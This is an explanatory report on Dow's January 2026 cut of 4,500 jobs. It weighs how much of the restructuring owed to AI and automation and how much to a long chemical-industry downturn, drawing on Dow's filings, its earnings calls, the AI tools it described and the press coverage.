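# Dow's January 2026 job cuts and the part played by AI and automation

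## What did Dow announce on 29 January 2026?

On 29 January 2026 the American chemical company Dow announced that it would cut about 4,500 jobs, roughly 13% of its workforce, under a restructuring programme called Transform to Outperform. Dow (2026) said in a press release that it aimed to add at least $2 billion to its yearly earnings by the end of 2028, "in part by utilizing AI and automation". Trade journalists quickly picked up on this phrase, including Majid in *Dow cuts 4,500 jobs as automation and AI expand*. But Dow was also losing money in a long downturn in the chemical industry, and it had cut jobs the year before. It has not published a figure for how many of the 4,500 job cuts are due to AI.

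### The company

Dow is based in Midland, Michigan. In 2025 it had sales of about $40 billion, employed about 34,600 people and ran manufacturing sites in 29 countries. Most of its customers are other manufacturers. A large part of the business starts with crackers, plants that heat ethane (from natural gas) or naphtha (from oil) until the molecules break apart into ethylene. Other plants then link the ethylene into polyethylene, the plastic used in bags, films and bottles.

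Dow (2026) reported sales of $9.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and gave the sales of each of its three segments. Packaging & Specialty Plastics, which includes the crackers and the polyethylene plants, made up about half of the total, at $4.7 billion. Industrial Intermediates & Infrastructure sold $2.7 billion of construction chemicals, de-icing fluids and ingredients for polyurethane (the foam in insulation and car seats). Performance Materials & Coatings sold $1.9 billion of silicones and of acrylic materials used in paint.

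### The job cuts

Dow's board approved the severance spending on Monday 26 January, three days before the public announcement, according to Dow's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Companies listed in the United States use this form to report important events to the securities regulator. The report describes a worldwide reduction of approximately 4,500 "roles", Dow's word for jobs on its own payroll. A company can cut a role without dismissing anyone, for example by leaving a post empty when its holder retires, but Dow's board set aside hundreds of millions of dollars for severance, so it plainly expected many dismissals.

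Reports put the cut at either 12% or 13% of the workforce. Cutting 4,500 jobs from a workforce of 34,600 is a reduction of 13.0%. Some journalists rounded the headcount up to 35,000, which gives 12.9%. They would get 12% only by dropping the decimal instead of rounding.

The 4,500 job cuts do not include people who work for Dow through other firms. Karen Carter, then chief operating officer and chief executive since July 2026, told investors that the programme would also bring "a reduction of third-party roles and resources", according to the transcript in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Dow Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). She did not say how many, so the total number of roles cut is larger than 4,500 by an unknown amount.

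Two earlier rounds of job cuts are easy to confuse with this one. In January 2025 Dow announced about 1,500 cuts as part of a $1 billion savings plan. Later that year it added about 800 more through plant closures in Europe and elsewhere. IMPO's *Dow to Shut Down Three Facilities* reported these as separate from the 1,500.

### What Dow expected to gain and to spend

Dow set its target in operating EBITDA, which means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding items the company treats as exceptional. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of plants and other assets over the years a company uses them. These charges are large for a company that owns crackers, so its operating EBITDA can look tolerable when other measures look bad. In the last quarter of 2025, Dow reported operating EBITDA of $741 million. Subtracting depreciation and amortisation left $33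 million. After interest, tax and the exceptional items, the company had a net loss of $1.5 billion.

An extra dollar of operating EBITDA is still, other things being equal, an extra dollar of profit before tax. The catch is that the measure can leave out what the company spent to get it. Companies commonly class restructuring charges as exceptional, and Dow listed the programme's costs apart from its gains:

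| Year | New gain in operating EBITDA | Yearly gain reached | Cash cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $500 million | $500 million | $800–1,000 million |
| 2027 | $1,200 million | $1,700 million | $300–500 million |
| 2028 | $300 million | $2,000 million | none |

The "yearly gain reached" is a running total of Dow's targets. On this schedule, Transform to Outperform costs Dow $300–500 million more than it brings in during 2026 and pays for itself during 2027 if the gains arrive on time. These gains are in addition to 2025 earnings and to the savings from an older $1 billion plan, which still had more than $500 million to deliver in 2026. The older plan therefore accounts for about half of the improvement that Dow promised investors for 2026 from the two programmes.

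Dow expects to pay a total of $1.1–1.5 billion in one-time cash costs to carry out the programme. Severance accounts for $600–800 million of this, or roughly $133,000 to $178,000 for each of the 4,500 roles. Dow will pay this money to the people losing their jobs, though some trade reports presented it as savings. The European Rubber Journal's *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs under ‘transformation programme'* (2026) and Majid reported it correctly.

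The other $500–700 million presumably includes the $70–90 million that Dow estimated, in its securities filing, it would cost to carry out the workforce reduction, not counting severance. Dow did not itemise the rest in the filing or the press release. It may include new software or AI systems, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the money goes to either.

Dow projected that about two thirds of the $2 billion gain, or about $1.3 billion, would come from productivity and the rest from growth. It did not say how much of the productivity share would come from payroll. If the 4,500 job cuts supplied all of it, each would have to save Dow nearly $300,000 a year, which seems high for an average job even with benefits and overheads. Some of the money probably comes from elsewhere, and on the earnings call Carter also cited fewer third-party workers, cheaper raw materials and better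 logistics. The $2 billion is therefore a poor estimate of what Dow gains from the job cuts alone, and an even poorer estimate of what it gains from AI.

### Automation, AI and AI washing

Dow's phrase joins AI and automation, which overlap. Automation means having machines or software do steps that people used to do, and much of it involves no AI. For example, companies have for decades used programs that pay every invoice under $1,000 if it matches a purchase order. AI here means software that has learned from data to do things nobody could easily write out as rules, such as reading a customer's rambling email and working out which order it concerns. Using AI to do a clerk's work is a form of automation, but a company that automates may only be installing workflow software it could have bought in 2010.

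Dow did not say how many of the job cuts were due to AI and how many to other automation. If Dow cut a job because an ordinary accounting system now does the work, that cut would fall under "AI and automation" as Dow used the words, even though AI did not replace anyone.

"AI washing" means presenting a decision as a result of AI when the company made it mainly for other reasons. An employer short of money might do this because investors tend to prefer a company that is modernising to one in trouble. A true statement can give the same impression if it makes AI more prominent than its share in the decision deserves. To judge whether a case is AI washing, one needs some idea of what the company would have done without AI, because the company's mention of AI is not enough to tell.

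### How investors reacted

Dow's shares fell 5.8% in morning trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026). Dow published its quarterly results and forecast the same morning, so the fall does not show how investors judged the job cuts or AI. The company expected sales of $9.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 9% below analysts' average prediction of $10.33 billion. Its quarterly results were slightly better than expected, with an adjusted loss of 34 cents a share where analysts had predicted 46 cents.

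Investors also learned that morning that Dow would finish its cracker project in Alberta, Canada, two years late. Dow expected the project to return at least 8% to 10%, which Jim Fitterling, then chief executive, described as "at the low end". So much news came out within a few hours that it is impossible to tell from the share price what investors thought of any one item. The weak sales forecast is the most likely reason for the fall, though that is a guess.

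### Where the jobs are going

Dow announced the total number of job cuts in January but, Reuters noted, did not detail which business units or sites would lose jobs. On the call, Carter spoke of changing expectations for "where and how work gets done", which suggests that Dow meant to move some work as well as eliminate some, but she named no countries or occupations. Dow described the programme as an "ongoing" analysis of the whole company, so it may not yet have decided where the cuts would fall. It promised to consult local stakeholders as each country's rules require. In much of Europe, employers must inform and consult employees' representatives before large dismissals, and most of the local figures now public come from Europe.

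The largest is in the Netherlands, where Dow told staff and their representatives in early June 2026 that 605 jobs would go, according to a report relayed in Drimble's *Chemieconcern Dow schrapt honderden banen in Nederland* (2026). The cuts cover the sites at Terneuzen, Delfzijl and Dordrecht. Dow had not disclosed the split between them when the case was recorded in the EU agency Eurofound's database of large restructurings, as *Dow Chemical, Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2026). The chairman of the works council, which represents employees inside the company, thought direct dismissals highly likely because voluntary departures were unlikely to account for so many jobs.

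Dow is cutting about a fifth of its Dutch jobs by either of two headcounts, compared with 13% for the company as a whole. Drimble gives 2,800 employees for the whole country, while Pascoe (2026), in *Dow to cut 600 jobs in the Netherlands, citing high energy costs*, gives about 3,200 for Terneuzen alone. The larger number may include contractors.

Dow and the unions had agreed a social plan, the terms on which people leave, by early August, and the company scheduled its first talks with affected employees for Monday 10 August. It could take another year before everyone knows what will happen to them, according to Drimble's *Dow schrapt 605 banen en start nu de gesprekken met medewerkers* (2026). Eurofound had listed 31 December 2026 as the expected end date of the process, which now looks too early.

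In Germany, Dow is cutting 110 of the 1,100 jobs at its Stade site, near Hamburg, according to Eurofound's *Dow, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026). The head of the site promised to make the cuts in a socially responsible way, without saying how.

In Spain, Dow first planned to dismiss 138 people, roughly 19% of its Spanish workforce, mostly at the petrochemical complex in Tarragona. Employees' representatives asked the Spanish Congress for cheaper energy and a halt to the dismissals (Diari Catalunya, *Dow workers in Tarragona demand measures to avoid 138 layoffs*). By 13 October 2026 the number had fallen to 116. Eurofound described talks with the unions as still under way at that point, but in its worldwide entry for Dow, updated the same day, it described the dismissal procedure as complete (Eurofound, 2026).

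The biggest gap in the figures is for the United States. People Matters' *Dow starts workforce reductions in Midland amid 4,500 global job cuts* (2026) reports that Dow began notifying employees in Midland in June, and that some of them posted on social media about losing their jobs. Dow spokeswoman Rachel Schikorra declined to give figures for individual sites "out of respect for our people". The article also cites reports of more than 100 layoffs that month at Dow's plant in Seadrift, Texas, but does not make clear whether these count towards the 4,500.

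The Dutch, German and Spanish figures add up to 831 jobs, or a little over 930 with Seadrift, which is about a fifth of the announced total. The local figures are also not broken down by occupation. An accounts clerk in Midland and a process operator in Terneuzen differ greatly in their exposure to AI, and Dow has not published how many of each it is cutting.

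## What did Dow say AI and automation would do?

In January 2026 Dow's executives said that AI and automation would help the company reach its earnings target by making its work simpler and cheaper. They also gave advances in AI as one reason for starting Transform to Outperform. They did not say that AI would replace any particular group of workers, and a spokesperson declined to say how many of the 4,500 job cuts were related to AI.

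### The filing and the press releases

Dow gave its most formal account of the job cuts in its report to the US securities regulator. Companies use Item 2.05 of this report to describe plans to dismiss workers or close plants and the circumstances that led to them. Under that item, Dow wrote that the programme would raise earnings by simplifying how the company operates, reducing its costs and speeding up its growth. Dow did not mention AI or automation there.

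The phrase about AI appears further down in the same filing, in the press release that Dow attached in full. So Dow told the regulator about AI, but left it out of the passage explaining the job cuts. The omission is only weak evidence that AI was unimportant, because the explanation is a single sentence and companies tend to put as little as they can in these forms.

Dow mentioned AI once in the press release, in the opening paragraph, where it said a $2 billion increase in its yearly earnings would come "in part" from AI. That could mean a twentieth of the increase or most of it. The 4,500 roles come up later, in a sentence about severance costs. Dow expected AI to help with growth as well as productivity, and growth can raise earnings without job cuts. For example, if AI helps a salesperson find a new customer for silicones, the extra profit counts towards the $2 billion.

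Neither Jim Fitterling nor Karen Carter mentioned AI in their quotes in Dow's press release. Fitterling came closest when he spoke of "leading-edge technologies". In the quarterly results that Dow published the same morning, he spoke of "adopting the best available technologies". Both phrases could include AI, but they could equally describe other technology, such as a new accounting system.

### The earnings call

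Fitterling and Carter said more about AI when they spoke to investors that morning. According to the transcript from S&P Global Market Intelligence, Fitterling said that many of Dow's markets were "fundamentally shifting". He said that geopolitics, "rapid advances in AI and automation" and economic volatility called for new approaches, and that this was why Dow had launched the programme.

That makes AI one of Dow's stated reasons for the programme, but Fitterling was talking about a change outside the company. He did not explain how AI was shifting the markets for plastics or paint ingredients. AI also affects Dow's business in other ways, though none of them is a reason to employ fewer people. Matthew Blair, an analyst at the investment bank Tudor, Pickering, Holt, asked whether AI's demand for electricity would make natural gas, and the ethane that comes with it, scarcer or more expensive.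 Fitterling thought the extra demand was good for Dow because it would encourage gas companies to produce more gas and extract more ethane. Dow also sells silicones for electronics.

Carter came closer to connecting AI with the job cuts. She listed four early opportunities Dow had identified. The first was to simplify the operating model, and she mentioned the 4,500 roles there. The second was to "adopt new ways of working" by using automation and AI to streamline all of Dow's processes. She expected this to bring "lower cost and improved efficiency across the entire organization". The other two were to modernise how Dow grows with its customers and to reset its costs.

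Carter therefore put the job cuts and AI under different headings, but she may still have thought they were related. A company that streamlines the way it handles orders will probably need fewer people to handle them, and executives do not usually arrange their presentations to show what causes what. But when asked how the programme differed from earlier ones, she said that Dow would look at its management layers "to reduce bureaucracy and complexity", a source of job cuts that requires no new technology.

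### How AI was supposed to save money

Frank Mitsch, an analyst at Fermium Research, asked the most direct question about AI. He wanted to know whether Dow was becoming confident that AI could help deliver the productivity savings, how much the company was spending on AI, and whether it had seen a return. Fitterling began by stressing that "it's not all AI", then gave the fullest explanation anyone at Dow offered that day.

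He said Dow had concentrated in earlier rounds of savings on paying less to suppliers and outside contractors. This time it would look at each work process from end to end, remove steps, and automate work that employees did by hand or passed from one person to another.

To process a hypothetical order for 40 drums of solvent, a sales assistant types it into one system, a credit clerk checks that the customer has paid earlier bills, a planner finds the stock, and an accounts clerk sends the invoice once the truck has left. Someone reviewing the process might notice that the sales assistant and the planner both check the delivery address, and drop one of the checks. Ordinary software could approve credit for customers who always pay on time. AI might read orders that arrive as scanned letters, or answer a customer who disputes the bill. Dow might then need half as many people for this work,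 with AI responsible for only some of the reduction.

Fitterling said AI would work on top of an "intelligent data hub" that Dow had already built. Chris Bruman, Dow's chief data and analytics officer, had described the hub in an interview with Bordoloi (2025). It holds data from almost every function and business in the company, with rules about who is responsible for each set of data and how good the data must be. Bruman said it gave Dow's data scientists their first single place to get data from across the company. This matters because a process like the solvent order leaves records in several systems, and a program with access only to the invoices could not detect that orders wait two days for a credit check.

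Fitterling expected AI to help Dow examine its processes and find steps to remove, which is different from having AI do the work. For example, if AI analysed a million orders and found that a certain approval never changed the outcome, Dow might abolish the approval and the job of the person who gave it. AI would have helped to eliminate the job without taking over its work. It is unclear whether Dow would count this as a job cut due to AI, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should.

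The last step was to build the simplified process into Dow's computer systems. Fitterling said this was one way to "keep cost out". When a company dismisses people without changing the work, the remaining staff may struggle to do it all, and the company may start hiring again a year later. The savings are more likely to last if the work has gone too. So even a company that cuts jobs mainly because it is short of money has a good reason to automate at the same time.

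Fitterling also said some of the money from a cost-cutting programme before the 2025 one had gone into IT and digital capabilities. So Dow had paid for at least part of the groundwork before it announced Transform to Outperform. He did not say how much Dow had spent on AI, then or since.

### The examples Fitterling gave

Fitterling told Mitsch that many of Dow's functions were already using AI to work faster or more cheaply. His first examples were from the legal department. One was discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to find and hand over relevant documents. A large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails, and AI can pick out the ones a lawyer needs to read. Fitterling said the savings were big. Large companies often pay outside law firms for much of this work, so some of the savings may have come from legal fees rather than Dow's payroll.

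His other legal example was patent research, which checks whether someone has already patented an idea. Bruman had told Bordoloi about the same use in April 2025, nine months before the job cuts, which makes it less likely that Dow came up with the example to justify them. He said AI had reduced the time needed to review patents for new research from months to weeks or even days. But a faster review can help a chemist start the next experiment sooner, and Bruman did not mention reducing staff.

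Fitterling then turned to what he called "traditional AI". Dow periodically shuts down part of a plant for maintenance, which the industry calls a turnaround. Inspectors have to look at the outside of tall columns and the inside of large vessels, and workers often put up scaffolding to reach them. Dow can save much of this expense by using a camera drone or a crawler, a small robot that moves along the surface of the equipment. How much of this is AI is debatable, since a person can fly a drone and look at the pictures without it. Chemical companies also tend to hire contractors for scaffolding, so the savings would probably come from using fewer third-party workers, whom Dow counts separately from the 4,500.

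He also said Dow had not really started to combine AI with robots, though he thought it would at some point. This suggests that in January Dow did not expect robots to replace many plant operators soon.

Fitterling described the savings as "real numbers" but did not give any figures or say how many employees any of these systems had replaced or would replace. He said Dow wanted to keep its sales, technical service and application development staff, who help customers use its materials, close to customers. The company might move some of them to faster-growing regions, he said, and would automate work behind the scenes to support them. Dow may therefore have expected to save more in its offices than among the people who visit customers, but Fitterling did not say so directly.

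### Other AI systems at Dow

Dow and its suppliers have described several other AI systems, and their descriptions give a better idea of what the technology does at Dow. The suppliers want their products to look good, so their accounts are better evidence of what Dow was trying to do than of how well the systems worked.

The best-documented system checks freight invoices. Dow sends up to 4,000 shipments a day and spends several billion dollars a year on outbound shipping. About a fifth of the invoices, more than 100,000 a year, arrive as PDFs, and some are 20 pages long. Employees used to check these by hand for mistakes and overcharges. A Dow logistics manager quoted by Microsoft said there was often no way to tell whether the company had already processed an invoice or was paying too much.

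Dow worked with Microsoft to build two "agents", meaning AI programs that can carry out a series of steps for the user. One monitors incoming email for PDF invoices, extracts the figures, compares them with the rates Dow negotiated, and flags any discrepancies on a dashboard. The other is a chatbot that employees can use to investigate. When a Microsoft engineer tried it on eight months of charges, covering 43,000 shipments, he found a $30,000 surcharge where the usual amount was about $5,000.

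This is the clearest public example of AI doing work that Dow's employees used to do, but Dow expected to save money mainly by not overpaying its carriers. Melanie Kalmar, then Dow's chief information officer, said that even a 1% improvement would mean substantial savings. If Dow spends $3 billion a year on freight, 1% is $30 million, which it could save without dismissing any clerks. That would be about 2% of the $1.3 billion that Dow wants from productivity.

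Microsoft (2024) reported that Dow expected to save millions of dollars on shipping in the first year. In a 2025 account, Microsoft still described the savings as something Dow expected once it had extended the system to all kinds of shipping worldwide, and did not say how much Dow had saved so far or whether any invoice checkers had lost their jobs. A Dow manager said that the system would free them for "higher value work".

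By November 2024, 20% of Dow's workforce also had access to Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose AI assistant. The share was nearly 60% at the time of the 2025 account. These figures don't measure how often employees used Copilot or how much time it saved them.

Another system is meant to spot problems early in the furnaces of Dow's crackers and keep them running for more of the year. The software company C3 AI supplies the platform, and Dow adds its own models, including models of decoking, the removal of carbon that builds up inside the furnace tubes. Debra Bauler, Dow's chief information and digital officer, discussed this work at a C3 AI conference in March 2026 and said the two companies had been working together for about four years. The transcript appears in C3 AI's *Enterprise AI That Manufactures Results*.

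A furnace that runs for more days makes more ethylene, so Dow can benefit from this system without employing fewer operators. When the interviewer raised autonomous plants, Bauler said it would be some time before Dow could do without people to oversee the decisions. Like C3 AI, Dow has a commercial reason to praise the system, because it licenses a version to other companies that run furnaces.

Bauler also divided Dow's uses of AI into three groups. Some are personal, such as a manager using Copilot to write year-end reviews. Some belong to one area, such as research or the furnaces. The rest are in company-wide processes, such as "order to cash", which runs from a customer's order to the payment, and "hire to retire", which covers everything the company does to manage an employee. Dow had identified nine or ten such processes.

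Fitterling and Carter had talked about these same company-wide processes in January. About five weeks after Dow announced the job cuts, Bauler said the company was "starting to look at" how to use AI agents and other automation in them more extensively. Dow therefore seems to have settled on 4,500 roles before it had put much of this AI in place, relying partly on what it expected the technology to do later.

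Her description of Dow's computer systems also makes the task sound harder than Fitterling had suggested. Some of Dow's programs are in Visual Basic 6, a programming language from 1998, and people around the world wrote their own solutions over many years. Bauler hoped a new AI coding tool from C3 AI could help clean this up, and wanted to try it soon. Dow may be able to build a good data hub on top of old programs, but automating a process from end to end will often require changing or replacing them.

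Bruman told Bordoloi that Dow had been using AI for more than two decades. Its predictive models forecast demand, help to set prices, identify deliveries likely to go wrong and give early warning of faults in manufacturing equipment. He said, without giving figures, that these models had made forecasts much more accurate and reduced maintenance costs. With generative AI, the kind that produces text, Dow had deliberately chosen a handful of important problems rather than start dozens of projects. Microsoft's accounts mention over 100 possible uses for agents in the supply chain, but at that stage Dow had only identified these uses, not built them.

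Dow's staff also have an AI tool, the Market Intelligence Hub, for following their markets. It summarises news and reports, and employees can ask its chatbot about Dow's own market data and information from the web (Dow, 2025). An analyst who used to compile a weekly digest might have less to do, but Dow did not mention job cuts when it announced that the hub had won an industry award.

In slides for a Royal Society of Chemistry webinar, Braun (2025), a scientist at Dow, listed other "opportunities" for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These included detecting leaks, working out the causes of accidents, estimating the reliability of equipment from its logs, helping operators to troubleshoot, and analysing customers' complaints. People at Dow were therefore thinking about AI for its plants as well as its offices, though the list is not evidence that Dow was using any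 of these systems.

### What Dow claimed and what it left open

In January, Fitterling said that advances in AI were among the changes that made the programme necessary, and Dow said in its press release that AI and automation would help it reach its earnings target. The second claim is more specific, and Fitterling's examples and the systems above partly support it, because they show that Dow was using AI to reduce costs before 2026.

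Dow did not claim that AI caused particular job losses, but it is reasonable to infer that it expected AI to cause some. Carter said that automation and AI would lower costs across the whole organisation, and it would be surprising if none of the savings came from employing fewer people. Carter's statement does not show how many jobs were involved.

A Dow spokesperson declined to tell the trade magazine Chemical Processing how many of the 4,500 cuts were directly related to AI, or how the company would deploy the technology. Sarah Young, Dow's director of corporate media relations, wrote in an email that the aim was to remove complexity, reduce bureaucracy and break down silos. She said Dow would decide which jobs to cut based on "business need and the roles required going forward". That description would fit almost any job cut, including one that had nothing to do with AI.

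Dow seems more likely to have had no good estimate than to have withheld one, because it was still analysing its processes and had not announced which jobs would go. The number would be hard to work out even after the cuts. In the solvent example, a clerk might lose her job because of a simpler procedure, a new credit rule and an AI system that reads letters, and no personnel file would record how much each contributed.

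### How journalists reported it

Some journalists gave AI a much larger role than Dow had. Reuters put weak revenue and "sluggish demand" in its headline and did not mention AI until the third paragraph. The Associated Press headline, *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs as emphasis shifts to AI* (2026), gave AI and automation as the context for the cuts. The version of the AP article that Michigan Public carried did not mention the weak demand for chemicals or Dow's losses. It did mention the company's earlier job cuts and savings plan, but someone who read only this version could easily think that AI was the main reason for the new cuts.

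The word "as" is part of the trouble because it can mean either "while" or "because". Majid's trade headline is also ambiguous, with Dow cutting jobs "as" automation and AI expand. The Associated Press went further in the article itself, reporting that Pinterest, "like Dow", had said it was cutting jobs partly because it was using more AI. Dow had used the words "in part" about its earnings target, not about the job cuts. CBS News, which wrote in its headline that Dow was "shifting emphasis" to AI and automation, made the same comparison with Pinterest.

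Other outlets reused the agencies' articles under their own headlines. The Independent opened *Dow chemical company to cut 4,500 jobs* with the Associated Press text and mentioned Dow's push for more AI in the rest of the headline. Allwork.Space, a website about the workplace, published the Reuters article, which was mostly about weak demand, as *Dow Slashes 13% Of Workforce, Accelerates AI Push Amid Industry Slump* (2026). Anyone counting headlines to see how often companies blame AI for job cuts would classify the same article differently depending on where they found it.

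The trade press was just as divided. Polimerica's *Dow to cut costs and jobs through AI and automation* (2026) made the strongest claim in its headline, although the article correctly reported that AI was part of how Dow would improve its earnings. European Rubber Journal left AI out of its headline and referred to a "transformation programme". Manufacturing Dive described a cost-savings programme and mentioned AI further down, in quotes from Fitterling and Carter on the call.

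Some reports also changed the facts slightly. Quartz presented the layoffs as part of a shift towards AI and said they would add $2 billion to revenue, but Dow's target was for earnings. Chemical Processing, which had done the most to find out how many cuts were due to AI, went on to call the whole programme "the AI initiative" and reported Fitterling as saying that it would help Dow deal with the industry's downturn. In the press release, he said this about the programme in general and mentioned only "leading-edge technologies".

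Bauler objected in March that the media sometimes made it sound as if AI was solving all of Dow's problems, when it was only "a portion" of the programme. She had a point, but Dow had encouraged such coverage by naming only AI and automation as methods in the press release sentence that announced the $2 billion target.

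## How weak was the chemical market, and what did it do to Dow's finances?

Dow made a net profit of $1.2 billion in 2024 and a net loss of $2.4 billion in 2025. It sold about as much as before, but its prices fell by 7%, mainly because there were more chemical plants than the world needed. Restructuring charges and write-downs made up about three quarters of the 2025 loss before tax. Dow would have lost money even without these and other exceptional items, and it was spending far more on plants and dividends than its operations brought in. Dow therefore had a strong reason to cut costs whether or not AI could help.

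### How a plastics maker earns money

The plastic for a bread bag passes through a cracker and then a polyethylene plant before Dow sells it as pellets to a film manufacturer. According to Dow's *2025 Annual Report*, the business that runs the crackers supplies ethylene to Dow's other businesses at roughly the market price. When ethylene is expensive, the cracker looks very profitable and the polyethylene plant looks bad, even if Dow overall is no better off.

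The integrated margin avoids this problem because it is what a producer earns per pound of plastic over the whole chain. In an invented example, the ethane for a pound of polyethylene costs 10 cents, running the two plants costs 15 cents, and the pellets sell for 40 cents, which leaves an integrated margin of 15 cents. If the price drops to 35 cents and costs stay the same, the margin falls to 10 cents, so a one-eighth drop in price cuts the producer's earnings by a third.

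Dow's prices also depend on other companies' costs of making plastic. Many crackers in Europe and Asia use naphtha, which comes from oil and usually costs more than ethane. As long as customers need plastic from those plants, the price has to be high enough to keep them running, which gives companies with cheap ethane a higher profit margin. About 85% of Dow's cracking uses light feedstocks such as ethane, so Dow tends to do well when oil is expensive. Fitterling told analysts in January 2026 that low oil prices had been part of the problem.

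A cracker also costs a lot to own even when idle, so producers have an incentive to keep selling at poor prices as long as those prices cover feedstock and energy costs. This is one reason a glut can last for years.

### What one cent a pound is worth

Jeff Zekauskas, a chemicals analyst at JPMorgan, interviewed Fitterling at an investor conference in March 2026 and recalled that Dow had put its low-cost integrated ethylene in the Americas at 25 billion pounds (Dow, 2026). If Dow makes this much every year, and each pound of ethylene ends up in about a pound of plastic, a change of one cent per pound in the integrated margin is worth $250 million a year.

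A change of eight cents a pound in plastic prices would be worth $2 billion to Dow, which is its entire target for Transform to Outperform. Prices can move that far in a few weeks. In March 2026, after war disrupted supplies from the Middle East, Dow announced an increase of ten cents a pound in a single month.

The oil price has a large effect for the same reason. Zekauskas said a $10 change in the price of a barrel had historically moved prices by four or five cents a pound. If Dow's ethane costs stayed the same, that would add or remove $1.0–1.25 billion a year on the same 25 billion pounds.

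Polyethylene prices in North America fell by three cents a pound in April 2025, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of Dow's July call. On 25 billion pounds, a fall of that size would cost $750 million if it lasted a year. The actual cost to Dow was probably lower, since some of those pounds go into other products or are sold outside North America. By comparison, Dow's cost-cutting plan saved it a little over $400 million in all of 2025.

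Costs can also reduce the margin. In October, Dow told investors to expect the margin to fall by about one cent a pound globally in the fourth quarter, because it thought the weather would make natural gas and ethane more expensive. At the time, it was trying to raise prices by five cents. Carter had also expected prices to rise in the previous quarter, but they stayed flat.

### Too many plants

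Most of the downturn figures below come from Dow's executives, who had an interest in blaming the industry rather than their own decisions. The analysts who questioned them were more sceptical about demand but also treated excess capacity as a serious problem.

Fitterling estimated that the world's ethylene plants were running at around 75% of capacity before the war, and he thought producers would regain the power to raise prices at 85% or more. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *FQ3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he told investors in October that companies were closing about 9.3 million tonnes of yearly capacity, with 4.4 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 4.9 million in Asia and the Pacific. There was speculation about closing another 13 million tonnes, more than half of it in China. He said the total would approach 10% of the world's capacity.

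If the whole 10% closed and demand stayed the same, the remaining plants would run at about 83% of capacity, just below Fitterling's threshold. If only the 9.3 million tonnes closed, the rate would be about 78%. Neither calculation includes new plants that open in the meantime.

China is the main uncertainty. Its government has been campaigning against "involution", its term for ruinous competition between companies that have overbuilt. Hassan Ahmed, an analyst at Alembic Global Advisors, said he kept hearing that China never cancels a chemical plant it has announced. Fitterling had no data to contradict this, though he thought some projects might be delayed because the Chinese market was slow. By January, he had still seen no substantial results from the campaign.

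Fitterling also said that China had become self-sufficient in certain grades of plastic and that much of its new capacity was not cheap to run. Foreign producers lose customers when China makes its own plastic, and they face more competition elsewhere if Chinese companies export the surplus.

### Low-priced exports and tariffs

Dow complained repeatedly about dumping, which means selling goods abroad below their home price or production cost. In September 2025 the US Department of Commerce made a preliminary finding that Chinese producers were dumping MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, in the United States. Carter told investors that Chinese imports had made up about 20% of the American MDI market.

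Fitterling said in October that American imports of MDI had fallen by about 80%. This should have helped Dow's American plants, and Carter reported some additional sales but little improvement in prices. Some of the Chinese MDI went instead to Europe, where Dow also sells MDI. Jeff Tate, the chief financial officer, expected lower margins in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India as Asian exporters redirected goods that would now face American duties. Import duties can protect a producer in one country, but they do not remove the surplus, and Dow, with plants in 29 countries, is likely to face it in other markets.

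China also planned to stop refunding a 13% tax to exporters of some products in April 2026. Fitterling thought this would help, because some exporters could not compete without the refund. Many countries refund sales taxes on exports, so the refund alone does not show that China was subsidising its producers.

Dow exports about 30% to 40% of the plastics it makes in North America, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's transcript of the January call. Michael Sison, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said on the call that polyethylene exports were earning no margin in most cases. Fitterling replied that Dow's cheap ethane and its mix of products made a big difference to what it earned. In March, he said American polyethylene exports had been profitable "for some time". Dow may well have earned more than the average exporter, but investors could not check because it did not publish a margin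 for its exports.

The trade war made exporting harder in other ways. Dow had expected flat prices in April, and Carter blamed their fall on tariff uncertainty, which had halted several export channels. Fitterling said customers and investors were waiting for the outcome of the trade talks, and that each new announcement led to another pullback. He also worried that US ethane sales to China could again be used as leverage.

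### High costs in Europe

Dow's sales in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India fell by 10% in 2025, and volume fell by 4%. In the United States and Canada, sales fell by 4%, but volume rose by 2%.

European producers suffer because energy is expensive and many of their crackers use naphtha, a costlier feedstock. Only about a third of a naphtha cracker's output is ethylene, Fitterling said. The rest is by-products such as propylene and benzene, which had not been worth much for a couple of years.

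Dow had idled one of its crackers at Terneuzen in the Netherlands and planned to close plants elsewhere in Europe. Fitterling estimated in January that 15% to 20% of Europe's ethylene capacity was closing. He had said in October that he did not know whether the European market would stop shrinking.

### Weak demand for houses and cars

Dow's products go into insulation, paint, pipes, car seats and other things that people buy less of when they put off moving house or replacing a car. Carter said about 40% of Dow's products were connected to infrastructure, which in the company's usage includes buildings. American mortgage rates were above 6% in October, and she thought the construction market could not recover properly until they fell below that. Tate said in January that sales of existing homes had risen for four months in a row but were still well below their historical average. American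 carmakers expected a weaker 2026.

Demand for packaging held up better because families still buy food when they are worried about money. Carter said shoppers were switching from well-known brands to supermarkets' own labels, which also come in plastic. The industry's polyethylene sales reached record levels in September and November 2025.

Matthew DeYoe, an analyst at Bank of America, was less impressed, pointing out in October that domestic polyethylene sales had grown by only 1% so far that year and that inventories had fallen in September because producers had cut output. Fitterling still believed that demand for polyethylene grew about 1.4 times as fast as the economy. DeYoe's sales figure suggests that even Dow's strongest large market was not growing fast enough to absorb much new capacity.

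AI was one of the few sources of growth. Fitterling said data centres were driving much of the construction under way, and Dow sells insulation for their cables and silicones for electronics. But these sales were too small to make up for weak demand elsewhere.

### What happened to Dow's earnings

Dow's net income peaked at $6.4 billion in 2021, according to company accounts compiled by edgar.tools. It was $4.6 billion in 2022 and then fell much further:

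| Year | Sales | Operating EBITDA | Net income | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $44.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 2024 | $43.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2025 | $40.0 billion | $3.3 billion | –$2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

The 2023 figure for operating EBITDA is Dow's reported operating profit plus depreciation and amortisation. Dow's annual result worsened by $8.8 billion between 2021 and 2025, more than four times what the company hopes to gain from Transform to Outperform.

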